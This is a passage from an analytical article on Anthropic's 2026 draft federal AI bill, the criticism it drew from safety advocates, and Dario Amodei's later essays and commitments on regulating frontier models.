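| Who can block a model | An agency, either directly or through a court | The Commerce Department, only through a federal court |
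| Grounds for blocking | Could include missing reports, a poor evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| State laws | Overridden only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review, with a possible role for agency rulemaking | The department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

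Safety advocates were furious. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require a judge to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving it available. The judge would also decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

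Calvin thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was, because it also prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Hashim considered the draft weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill from July, though he thought it improved on that bill in some areas, including company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But he thought it indefensible to fix the rules in statute and override the states when Clark, the co-founder, had recently said that AI might be fully improving itself within a year.

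Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered over the following days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his reply. Cimino said that congressional staff had asked to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He wrote that the damage thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to revisit them. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model is considerable and a government could abuse it.

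He also wrote that "since 2024" Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. That condition does not appear in the October 2024 statement, which says only that federal regulation "could also serve to pre-empt state regulation". Anthropic stated the condition explicitly in June 2026, and its draft bill then did not meet it.

Cimino compared the court process to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that in those cases a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. He wanted the same for AI, so that the government would take the model down first and the company could quickly challenge the decision afterwards. He also objected that the company would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

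Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary power after the Commerce Department forced it to switch off two models in June, and a formal process with a judge would have been much better. But a law can protect a company from arbitrary orders without making justified ones so hard to get. Anthropic's own framework had listed ways to do this, such as temporary measures that lapse unless a court upholds them.

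The draft is the best evidence for the charge of self-interest, though not as Andreessen and Sacks made it. They accused Anthropic of wanting strict rules to keep out competitors. The draft would have given Anthropic and its largest competitors a fairly comfortable law, under which they could choose their own evaluators and would have fewer states to worry about. Hashim thought it looked like the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government.

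Cimino explained that some members of Congress will not vote for any AI law that leaves the states free to regulate. This is true, and compromise is a normal part of lobbying. But the excuse is less convincing when a stronger bipartisan bill already exists, because Anthropic could have supported that bill and asked for changes.

### "Not a safe AI company"

By the autumn, Amodei had publicly called for more than the draft bill did. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing risks could catch up. Cimino said these ideas were too new to be in the draft.

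On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main accusation was that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's dropped promise to pause. By 24 November they had counted over 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so whether it deserved its reputation for safety had also become a commercial question.

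The accusation accurately describes what Anthropic does, and the company hardly denies it. It argues that others would build the technology anyway, and that a careful developer at the front can influence the rest. The statement doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar promises. The signatories also ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and they presumably didn't all mean the same thing by "safe".

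Amodei published a second essay on 30 November that set out principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training. This counts against the view that Anthropic would never slow down without a binding promise. But Anthropic chose the delay itself, and nobody outside the company could have required it.

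Amodei's new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argued that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Few people seemed satisfied. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants an early pause and an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

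A week later Amodei defended the company's record in a long post on X. According to 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report that translated the post, he argued that Anthropic had always pushed for the strictest rules that were politically achievable, and that both opponents of regulation and safety advocates had attacked it for this. He admitted that the company should not have presented the leaked text as a finished bill, and that the text's clause on state laws was too broad.

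Anthropic can reasonably defend its support for SB 53 as backing what was "politically achievable", since the bill became law where a stronger one had failed. That defence is less convincing for SB 1047, which was about a week from passing the legislature when Amodei wrote to Newsom without asking him to sign it. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than one already before Congress. The charge that Anthropic was half-hearted is therefore strongest where its support might have made the most difference to a stronger law. The charge fits much less well with the company's opposition to the ten-year ban on state laws, its political spending and its June framework.

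Amodei also made some new commitments in his post. He said Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and powers to delay or block dangerous models. He now wanted federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. If Anthropic keeps to that position, it will give up the limits on state regulation that the rest of the industry most wants from a federal law.
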